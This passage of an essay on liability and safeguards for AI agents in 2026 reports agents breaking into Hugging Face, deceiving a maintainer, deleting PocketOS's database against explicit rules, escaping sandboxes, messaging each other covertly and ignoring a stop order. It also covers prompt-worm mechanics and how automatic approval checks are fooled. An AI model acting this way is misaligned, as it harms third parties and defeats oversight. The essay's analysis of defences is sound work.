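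Ferguson's positions are consistent if supplying a tool is distinguished from using it. Rytr sold a tool to strangers, while OpenAI ran its own model on its own computers and so was both maker and user. But a pencil is a poor comparison even for Rytr, because the FTC had alleged that the service added specific details unrelated to what the user typed. Ferguson replied that a reviewer could treat the text as a first draft and correct it before posting. This is a reasonable answer for a writing service, but it depends on a person reading the output before it has any effect, and an agent's harness usually acts on the output without anyone reading it first.

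Intent is a separate problem in criminal law. A jury convicted Robert Morris under a statute that requires intentional access, and he certainly meant his worm to enter other people's machines. But a prosecutor might find nobody at OpenAI who intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that the hacking laws, both civil and criminal, are badly suited to agents' acts. A firm could therefore escape these laws because its agent chose the target, but it could still be sued for negligence.

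### A shotgun wired to a door

*Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa booby-trap case, shows how a court can treat a weapon that fires when nobody is there to pull the trigger. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that thieves had broken into repeatedly. In June 1967 Edward fastened a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at Bertha's suggestion to hit an intruder's legs. A month later Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg.

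Briney testified that he had not intended to injure anyone. A jury nevertheless awarded Katko $20,000 in damages and another $10,000 as punishment, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that an owner may not protect an empty building with a device that can kill or seriously injure a thief. Briney could not lawfully have shot Katko for stealing jars if he had been in the room, and using a wire gave him no more right to do so.

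Much of this applies to an agent left running overnight. The operator corresponds to Briney, the harness to the wire, and an incoming email to the opening door. It is no defence that the operator was asleep when the harm happened or did not know who the victim would be. The court's reasoning also suggests asking whether the operator could lawfully have done the same thing in person. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could not lawfully have broken into Hugging Face to look for clues.

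The comparison fails because the agent in AISI's test found the software maintainer's project for itself, while Briney's gun could fire only at the height and in the direction he had set, at whoever opened that door. It did what he had built it to do. If the gun had left the farmhouse and shot somebody in the next county, a jury would have had to ask whether he should have foreseen that it could move. That is a question about negligence, and the answer changes as evidence accumulates. In early 2025, an operator could plausibly have said that he could not have foreseen an agent acting this way, but after the incidents of 2026 the same claim would be hard to believe.

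Katko sued only the Brineys, not the shotgun's maker. The maker had no influence over where the Brineys aimed the gun, but a model's developer influences every step the agent takes.

### Dividing the blame at PocketOS

Brinsa divides control of an agent into three layers: developers set its instructions and default behaviour, deployers supply passwords and permissions, and users make requests. Splitting the developers again is useful because one company often trains the model and another builds the harness. The table applies this division to the deletion of PocketOS's database.

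| Party | What it controls | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and so which outputs are likely | Anthropic trained the model that generated the deletion command |
| Harness builder | Available tools, and which actions need confirmation | Cursor's program carried out the command |
| Deployer | Passwords, permissions, backups and monitoring | PocketOS left a powerful token within reach and kept its backups with the data |
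| User | The task | Somebody at PocketOS assigned routine work |

The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. Brinsa considers the token more important than the rules, since an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do, and this makes the deployer look most at fault. But the hosting company, which isn't in the table, could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone else, because it let a single command destroy the data without asking for confirmation. The user is least to blame, having asked for nothing dangerous. If someone asked an agent to rob a bank, the order of blame would be almost the reverse.

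A model developer's contract may require customers to accept all the risk, even risk that only the developer can reduce. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, has drafted a model state law that would void such terms in contracts between businesses. The draft treats the developer as the model's manufacturer unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer would then have to try to recover the money from the developer later. This could matter a great deal to American firms that run Chinese open-weight models.

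### Too few responsible parties or too many

Some philosophers think that autonomous systems can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He assumes that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known that it might happen. The makers and operators of a machine that learns may have neither, because they did not write the rules it follows and cannot predict what it will do. In that case nobody is responsible for the harm, because the machine cannot take the blame either.

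Maximilian Kiener (2025) argues the opposite in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*. He holds that many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice.

The dispute depends largely on what people must have controlled to be responsible. Nobody at OpenAI controlled the choice of Hugging Face, which supports Matthias's argument. But several people there controlled whether the tests ran, and staff had already seen agents using the software store to communicate. Briney did not know that Katko would come either. If control over a foreseeable risk is enough, several people were responsible for the incidents of 2026. A responsibility gap remains where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was a complete surprise, but such cases become rarer as companies learn what their agents do.

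Having several responsible parties does little to help a victim, because each can blame the others. Joint and several liability is a partial remedy, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of damage, and a court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the deployer, 30 per cent to the harness builder and 20 per cent to the model developer. If the deployer is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the victim receives $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. The rule favours victims at the expense of the party with the most money, which may be the least at fault. The Future of Life Institute's draft would allow this kind of liability for developers, distributors and deployers, with shares based on what each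 contributed to the harm.

These rules determine who pays, which is only part of what philosophers mean by responsibility. Even after an insurer has paid, someone may still want to know whom to resent for the attack on the maintainer.

### Making developers pay

In most negligence cases, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the test as a formula in 1947: leaving out a precaution is negligent if

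B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a monitoring system costs $200,000 a year and would lower the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It prevents an expected loss of 0.008 × $50 million, or $400,000, so a developer that does without it is negligent. If the system cost $600,000, the developer could leave it out without being negligent, and the victim of a break-in would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays in both cases.

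For agents, P, the probability of harm, is hard to determine. In June 2026, nobody had a good estimate of the chance that hacking tests would end in a real attack. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the company with the best information rather than to the court. But it also makes the company pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented, which may discourage useful work or keep smaller firms out of the market.

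A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm on the developers of the most advanced models. Victims could recover "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Because victims would not have to prove the last of these, a court would not have to decide whether the system had behaved more like a gun or more like a worm.

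Several proposals in Congress would also make it easier to sue developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, the news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published an outline of what is probably the same bill on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

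The SAFE AI Act's clause, as Transformer describes it, would hold the developer liable when an agent picks a stranger's server to attack by itself. The gun comparison fails here because nobody intended the attack, unlike when a criminal aims an agent at a bank. Hugging Face and the software maintainer were third parties in this sense. PocketOS was a customer, so its own loss might fall outside the clause, although the car-rental firms that depended on its database could have a better claim. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as unintended, because a developer could argue that a user who gave an agent a reckless task had intended whatever followed.

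Liability also has limits, however the law is worded. Victims are compensated only after the harm, and only as far as the responsible company can pay. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability is inadequate by itself for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour in its models may produce evidence that is later used against it in court, while one that doesn't look can more easily claim that it had no reason to know. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate these risks before any harm occurs.

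## Limiting who may use a model and when it may act

Liability applies only after somebody has been hurt, whereas much gun law is meant to prevent shootings. In the United States, licensed dealers must generally run a background check on a buyer, some states also require a licence, and federal law has generally barred civilians from owning newly made machine guns since 1986. Manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number, and many fit a safety catch. Each of these measures has a rough counterpart for AI agents.

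| Safeguard | With a gun | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the buyer | The dealer checks for a criminal record | The developer verifies who a customer is and what work they do |
| Restricted weapons | Civilians cannot buy a new machine gun | Only approved customers can use the most dangerous version of a model |
| Licence | The state approves the owner | The state approves the model before its release |
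| Trigger | The shooter fires each shot | A person approves each action before the harness executes it |
| Safety catch | The gun cannot fire until someone releases the catch | A program blocks risky actions until a person allows them |
| Duties on the maker | The maker marks and records every gun | The developer tests the model, reports incidents and keeps a way to shut it down |

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose some of these duties on the largest developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, when news of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in was alarming Congress. Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees these companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. The bill would also require them to report incidents and preserve the records. A kill switch differs somewhat from a gun's safety catch because it ends a loop that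 is already running. Somebody also has to notice the trouble first, and OpenAI was slow to do so in July.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards and eligible users.

Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that people could use a model this capable to carry out far-reaching cyberattacks or build bioweapons, so filters screen what customers ask. In most of the company's applications, queries flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. Security teams have to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Mythos, and life scientists have a similar programme.

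The arrangement began in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic planned to release Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

This is stricter than a gun shop's check in one respect, because Fable's filters keep working after the sale, whereas a gun dealer checks the buyer once and has no control over the gun afterwards. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

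The filters obstruct some legitimate work, and Anthropic has already revised Fable 5's biology safeguards because they flagged too many harmless queries. The filters seem to hinder work outside the filtered subjects only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent with its safeguards on, against 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. But these scores are averages over many sciences, so they reveal little about how the filters affect a virologist, whose whole job may fall within a filtered subject.

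Unlike a gun maker, which cannot disable every rifle it has sold, Anthropic can also withdraw a model after releasing it, because the model runs on servers that the company controls. Anthropic temporarily suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. Techzine reported that the US government had directed the company to block access.

### Approval before release

Anthropic chose these restrictions itself, whereas the MONITOR Act would let the government decide whether a model can be released. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent organisations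 would test the models. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It has no Republican backer, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Schiff can reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

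Supporters of binding rules don't trust the companies to write their own. ARI (2026), a campaign group, wrote to Senate leaders in September together with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. They argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory standards, independent testing and no weakening of state laws. A Senate draft from the same week met only some of these demands. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves.

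Unlike a gun licence, which concerns the owner, the MONITOR Act concerns the product, so it is more like the approval of a new drug. That is an advantage when the danger lies in the model's own tendencies. AISI tested an agent running on Mythos 5 in July, a month after the model's release, and the agent deceived a software maintainer. Similar testing in May might have revealed the problem before any customer had the model.

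But approval before release doesn't cover a model that its developer is still testing, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft, would therefore have government evaluators test models before a company deploys them internally, as well as before release.

Any such system also needs enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier proposal on this point. The proposal required CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate a model, but let the developer release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore have worked only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

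### A trigger for every action

Even an approved user with an approved model can start an agent that deletes the wrong file. The obvious remedy is to require the user's approval for each action instead of once for the whole task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file write and command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away.

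Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a careful reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. The review takes

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

for every hour that the agent would otherwise run. One person cannot keep up. If the agent waits for approval each time, it can take at most 120 actions an hour, and the reviewer can do nothing else. If the reviewer wants to spend only ten minutes an hour on the job, each action gets three seconds.

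Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93 per cent reported in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is worrying only if people also approve the dangerous ones.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The agent in the example would make its fiftieth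 request in a quarter of an hour.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It allowed only six that a tester had refused, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943.

The testers risked little, and someone whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to show that interruptions are unnecessary. Still, its figures on real use suggest that many people stop reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules allow almost anything.

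Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

People reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably turned down as a matter of taste, but even those rejections suggest that people read the plans.

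### Asking only about risky actions

If the agent in the example asked about one action in 20, the review would take five minutes an hour instead of 100, but choosing the right action to ask about is difficult.

Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither does editing a file inside the project folder, because the user can inspect the change and undo it. Most other actions, including system commands, web requests and launching sub-agents, go to a second model, which checks whether they are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and whether the user authorised them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After a refusal, the agent tries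 a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user.

In an early test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, this system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, which would be less than one mistake an hour for the agent in the example. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent when it was not. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The call to delete "budget" would be hard to judge for the same reason, because the user did ask the agent to delete duplicates.

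Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, then attacked the check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans.

The company still advises people to review important changes to production systems themselves. Reviewers in one experiment missed six out of seven dangerous commands, so the advice seems to make sense only if people get few enough requests to read them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works roughly this way. He uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but personally checks the reviews that Claude Code writes of other people's work.

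With this design, a second model instead of a person approves most of the actions that could do damage. This check is more like a gun's safety catch that sometimes fails than a person deciding when to fire.

### Harm by people who pass every check

A background check is meant to keep guns from people likely to misuse them. It doesn't address the risk that a careful, law-abiding owner's gun will pick its own target, because guns can't do that. Most of the alarm about agents in 2026 came from agents that picked their own targets while careful, law-abiding organisations were using them. AISI and OpenAI would both pass any check on buyers, and both had a legitimate reason to switch off the hacking filters. If anything, a programme that gives unfiltered models only to professionals will concentrate accidents of this kind among the people it approves.

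Smaller examples occur in ordinary office work. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another session, an agent tried to shut down about 2,000 running jobs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of GPUs. A third agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode stopped all three. A background check would not have flagged any of these users, because none of them had a bad motive.

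Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. None of these requires a malicious user. A prompt injection does involve an attacker, but one who never applied for access to the model.

A check could still cover competence, as a driving test does. A developer could give an unfiltered model only to customers who monitor their tests as they run. AISI did not do this in July. Monitoring would not have stopped the agent from inventing supporters, but it might have ended the episode in hours instead of three days.

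### Models that nobody can recall

All of these safeguards depend on somebody controlling access to the model. Nobody controls access to an open-weight model, and anyone who has the files can also remove the safeguards. Open-weight models often have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks. Licensing requirements would not stop a worm from running such a model on captured machines.

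Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found an average overall gap of four months between January and May 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on material that resembles the public questions.

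Restricting a closed model therefore delays public access to similar capabilities. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 around the turn of the year, and one as good as Mythos 5.2 in May or June 2027. Until then, approved defenders can search their own software for flaws with a better model than most criminals have.

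The value of the delay depends on how quickly repairs reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them in an update. Publishing a repair may therefore show attackers where the flaw is, and the open-weight model they use to exploit it doesn't need to be as good as the model that found it.

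The American ban on new machine guns still limits supply after 40 years because machine guns are hard to make and cannot be duplicated by copying a file. By contrast, a restriction on a model loses most of its effect within a year.

### The case against restriction

American gun-rights campaigners have long argued that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The argument applies better to models than to guns, since criminals can download an open-weight model for free. But open-weight models are some months behind closed ones, and the strength of the argument depends on that lag. If open-weight models caught up completely, filters on closed models would hinder mainly people who obey the rules. If they fell several years behind, the restrictions would work much more like the ban on machine guns.

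Restriction can also take a useful tool away from defenders. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, is less afraid of a rogue superintelligence than of cheap AI-assisted attacks on old infrastructure. Power and water companies still control equipment through protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979 and has no encryption. Many of these devices accept commands from any computer that can reach them. An engineer at a small water company who asks for help securing such a system may get an answer from a weaker model, because the filters cannot easily distinguish that question from an attacker's. The engineer could apply for verification, but large organisations are better equipped to do that and probably need the help less. Restriction can also take away the benefits of open-weight models, which users can adapt to their own needs and collaborate on more easily, according to Semafor's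 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Duncan's larger objection is that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. Large developers do have an incentive to do this, because they can spread the cost of a licence over billions of dollars in revenue and a new developer cannot. A developer of open-weight models might be unable to get a licence at all if the conditions included control over the model after its release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. Schiff is glad that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation, but Duncan would find the same request suspicious. Restricted release already lets Anthropic decide who counts as a defender, and the suspension of Fable 5 suggests that the White House can make that decision for everyone.

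This concentration is a serious drawback, though much of it comes from the expense of training the most advanced models and would exist without a licence. A law that applied only to those models would not affect most developers. Duncan's own fear of cheap hacking of brittle infrastructure also gives some support to restriction, since a six-month delay would postpone such hacking.

He is more persuasive about who would do the testing. Engineers and safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area change jobs often and know one another, so an evaluator from that circle may be independent only in name. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations of this kind. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, would reduce the problem but give the state more control over who may release a model.

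## Containing agents and training them to behave

Administrators responded to the Morris worm by repairing the flaws it used, disconnecting machines from the network and sharing what they found. Checking who was fit to own a worm could not have stopped it. The worm comparison therefore supports similar safeguards for AI agents, ones that limit what a program can reach and how long it can run. These safeguards work the same way whether the program's owner is a criminal, a careless engineer or a government institute.

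Security staff have used most of these safeguards for decades, and governments now recommend them for agents. In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised a longer report it had written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NCSC warned against giving agents overly broad access and noted that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the centre was urging organisations to adopt sandboxes, oversight and tight access controls.

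Each safeguard interrupts a different step:

| Safeguard | What it interrupts in a worm's spread | What it interrupts in an agent's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, or repairing known flaws | Entry to the next machine | Calls that break into a system through a flaw |
| Dividing a network into closed-off parts | The search for more machines | Calls to machines outside the agent's own part |
| Least privilege, or only the access a task requires | The use of captured accounts to go further | Calls that need a tool or password the agent lacks |
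| Sandbox | Effects outside the infected environment | The effect of a call on outside systems |
| Rapid shutdown | Copying from machines already infected | The next call to the model |
| Shared incident reports and response teams | Entry to machines the worm has not reached | The same failure in somebody else's loop |

### Why several modest defences can stop a worm

A worm keeps spreading only if its reproduction number, R, stays above 1. To see what each defence contributes, we can split the number of contacts into a daily rate k and the number of days d before somebody cleans the machine:

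R = k × d × p,

where p is the chance that a contact leads to an infection. Dividing the network lowers k, rapid shutdown lowers d and patching lowers p.

Suppose each machine infected by a worm tries to infect 4 others a day, stays infected for 10 days and succeeds in 6 per cent of its attempts. Then R, the average number of machines that each infected machine goes on to infect, is 4 × 10 × 0.06 = 2.4, and the outbreak will probably grow. Halving one of the three numbers leaves R at 1.2, which is still above 1. Cutting all three by 30 per cent reduces R to 2.8 × 7 × 0.042, or about 0.82, and the worm dies out. An organisation with mediocre defences of all three kinds can therefore be safer than one with a good defence of only one kind.

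### Patching against a worm that changes its method

Fixing a single flaw can reduce p to zero for a worm that can exploit only that flaw, but it lowers p much less for an adaptive worm, which can switch to another flaw.

Suppose every machine has five usable flaws, and an adaptive worm has a 30 per cent chance of finding and exploiting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of getting into a machine is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. Repairing one flaw on every machine lowers this to 76 per cent. Repairing four lowers it to 30 per cent, and repairing the fifth lowers it to zero. The last repair reduces the chance by 30 percentage points, compared with 7 for the first, so most of the benefit goes to organisations that repair every flaw.

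Many owners don't finish installing security fixes on their systems. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems without those fixes. The work of installing them is also growing. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for a rush of updates to deal with decades of neglected flaws. The Record, a security news site, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC chief technology officer who wrote it, expects AI to uncover hidden flaws so quickly that companies and governments will have to update at speed.

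The same discoveries could eventually make software safer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people who repair systems more than people who attack them. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells the tools that defenders would use, but its reasoning is sound, since no worm can use a flaw that defenders find and repair first.

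Patching software doesn't stop an agent from using a valid credential that was stored in the wrong place. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a genuine token it had found, without exploiting a software flaw.

### Fewer connections and fewer permissions

If every machine on a network of 100 can reach every other, an intruder on one of them has 99 targets. Dividing the network into ten closed groups of ten leaves the intruder nine targets and cuts the number of connected pairs from 4,950 to 450. The division hinders fixed and adaptive worms equally, because neither can attack a machine it can't reach, whatever flaws the machine has. In Guan and colleagues' experiment every machine could reach every other, so nobody has measured how much division would have slowed their worm.

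Real groups are never completely closed, because people need shared email, backups and software updates, and each shared service is a possible route between groups. OpenAI's agents found each other through a software store that served many separate sandboxes. The company has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also separated its riskier work from the internet, changed its network so that breaking into one job no longer automatically gives access to others, and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it.

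Least privilege would have helped at PocketOS. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the hosting company would have rejected the deletion regardless of the model's output. For the agent that tidies folders, a developer could replace the deletion tool with one that moves files to a holding folder for 30 days. The model might still remove the wrong budget, but the user could get it back.

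Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Krebs on Security (2026) describes what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over the private data. An email assistant's job gives it all three, but its owner can remove the third by letting it save drafts but not send them.

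Sandboxes are useful for the same reason, but James Wilson, an editor at the security programme Risky Business, said that far too many people install OpenClaw on their personal devices without any isolation. He would only use such an assistant in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), on a separate network with strict rules about what traffic can pass. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which users have to switch on, stopped the AgentWorm experiment completely.

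These safeguards make agents less useful. An agent with no network connection can't book a flight, and an assistant that can only save drafts leaves its owner to send every message. Before anything has gone wrong, when the safeguards seem to be achieving nothing, the owner has to decide how much inconvenience to accept.

### When reading is the dangerous step

Prompt worms are a problem for least privilege, because an infected agent does only what its owner allowed it to do. Zha and Wang argue that ordinary access control is therefore not enough. Security staff traditionally protect a system's integrity by controlling who can write to a file, and treat reading mainly as a matter of secrecy. But when a language model reads a file, the text can change what the agent does next. Zha and Wang describe the danger as a sequence:

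write(f, t1) ≺ read(f, t2) ≺ act(t3).

An outsider can cause harm through an agent when text they influenced goes into a file, the model later reads that file, and the agent then does something risky, such as changing its settings or messaging another agent. The file is harmless if no model reads it, and reading it does little damage if the agent has no risky tools at that moment.

The defence has four parts. The harness tracks text that came from outside and doesn't feed a file back to the model once such text has entered the file. It seals the settings files that an agent loads at every start. It allows only entries in a fixed format into the agent's trusted memory, because a free-form summary could carry the worm's instructions. When an agent must read something from outside, the harness then removes the agent's riskiest tools.

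Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no outsider's text can complete the sequence, however many agents it passes through, and they report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting ordinary work. The proof assumes that the harness keeps track of all outside text, even after a model has reworded it, and that may be the hardest part to build. The rules also don't address an agent's own mistakes, such as the folder agent deleting the wrong budget when it has read no outside text.

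### How quickly somebody can stop an agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox. Krebs on Security reports that she used her phone to order it to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb". Her setup had two faults. Her instruction to confirm and her order to stop were both just more text for the model to read, and she could only reliably stop it from a computer in another room.

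OpenAI can now stop a model's output without depending on how the model responds. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop the job. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

A switch that takes 35 seconds would have been too slow to stop the agent at PocketOS, which deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. It would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which went on for days, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own agents. A faster switch saves at most minutes or hours if nobody has noticed the problem.

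Monitoring therefore matters more than the speed of the switch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most uses and in every internal use that involves tools. If the monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, without anyone having to decide, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

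Halting an agent also can't undo what it has already done. An ordinary program the agent started on someone else's server will keep running, because that program doesn't need the model. OpenAI's switch covers only computers that OpenAI controls. A worm running an open-weight model on captured machines has no central switch, so defenders would have to find and clean those machines one by one, as they did in 1988.

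### Training without the internet

The largest change at OpenAI is that frontier training now takes place without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access in September.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline substitute for the outside world and put several layers of isolation around it. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these layers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

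These findings can support either side of the dispute over containment. OpenAI found the weaknesses through its own test and could fix them, which is how containment should work. But the engineers built these barriers after a public failure, when they had every reason to be careful, and the models still got through some of them. A later model may find gaps that the current ones missed.

### Reports that reach the next victim

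A response team like the one founded after the Morris worm can help others repair the same flaw or look for the same intruder sooner, though it can't protect the first victim.

The incidents of 2026 are a good argument for sharing reports early. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that many more cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light only in September. Agents under evaluation had used an old wiki to communicate, and some had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. The repository attack came before the one on Hugging Face, so a prompt public report might have led Hugging Face to check for exposed credentials. It would certainly have made OpenAI's staff less relaxed about the message board they had already noticed.

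OpenAI has since proposed something more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those in the older industries. The documents will also do little for anyone outside the company if it doesn't share them.

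### What the NCSC has seen

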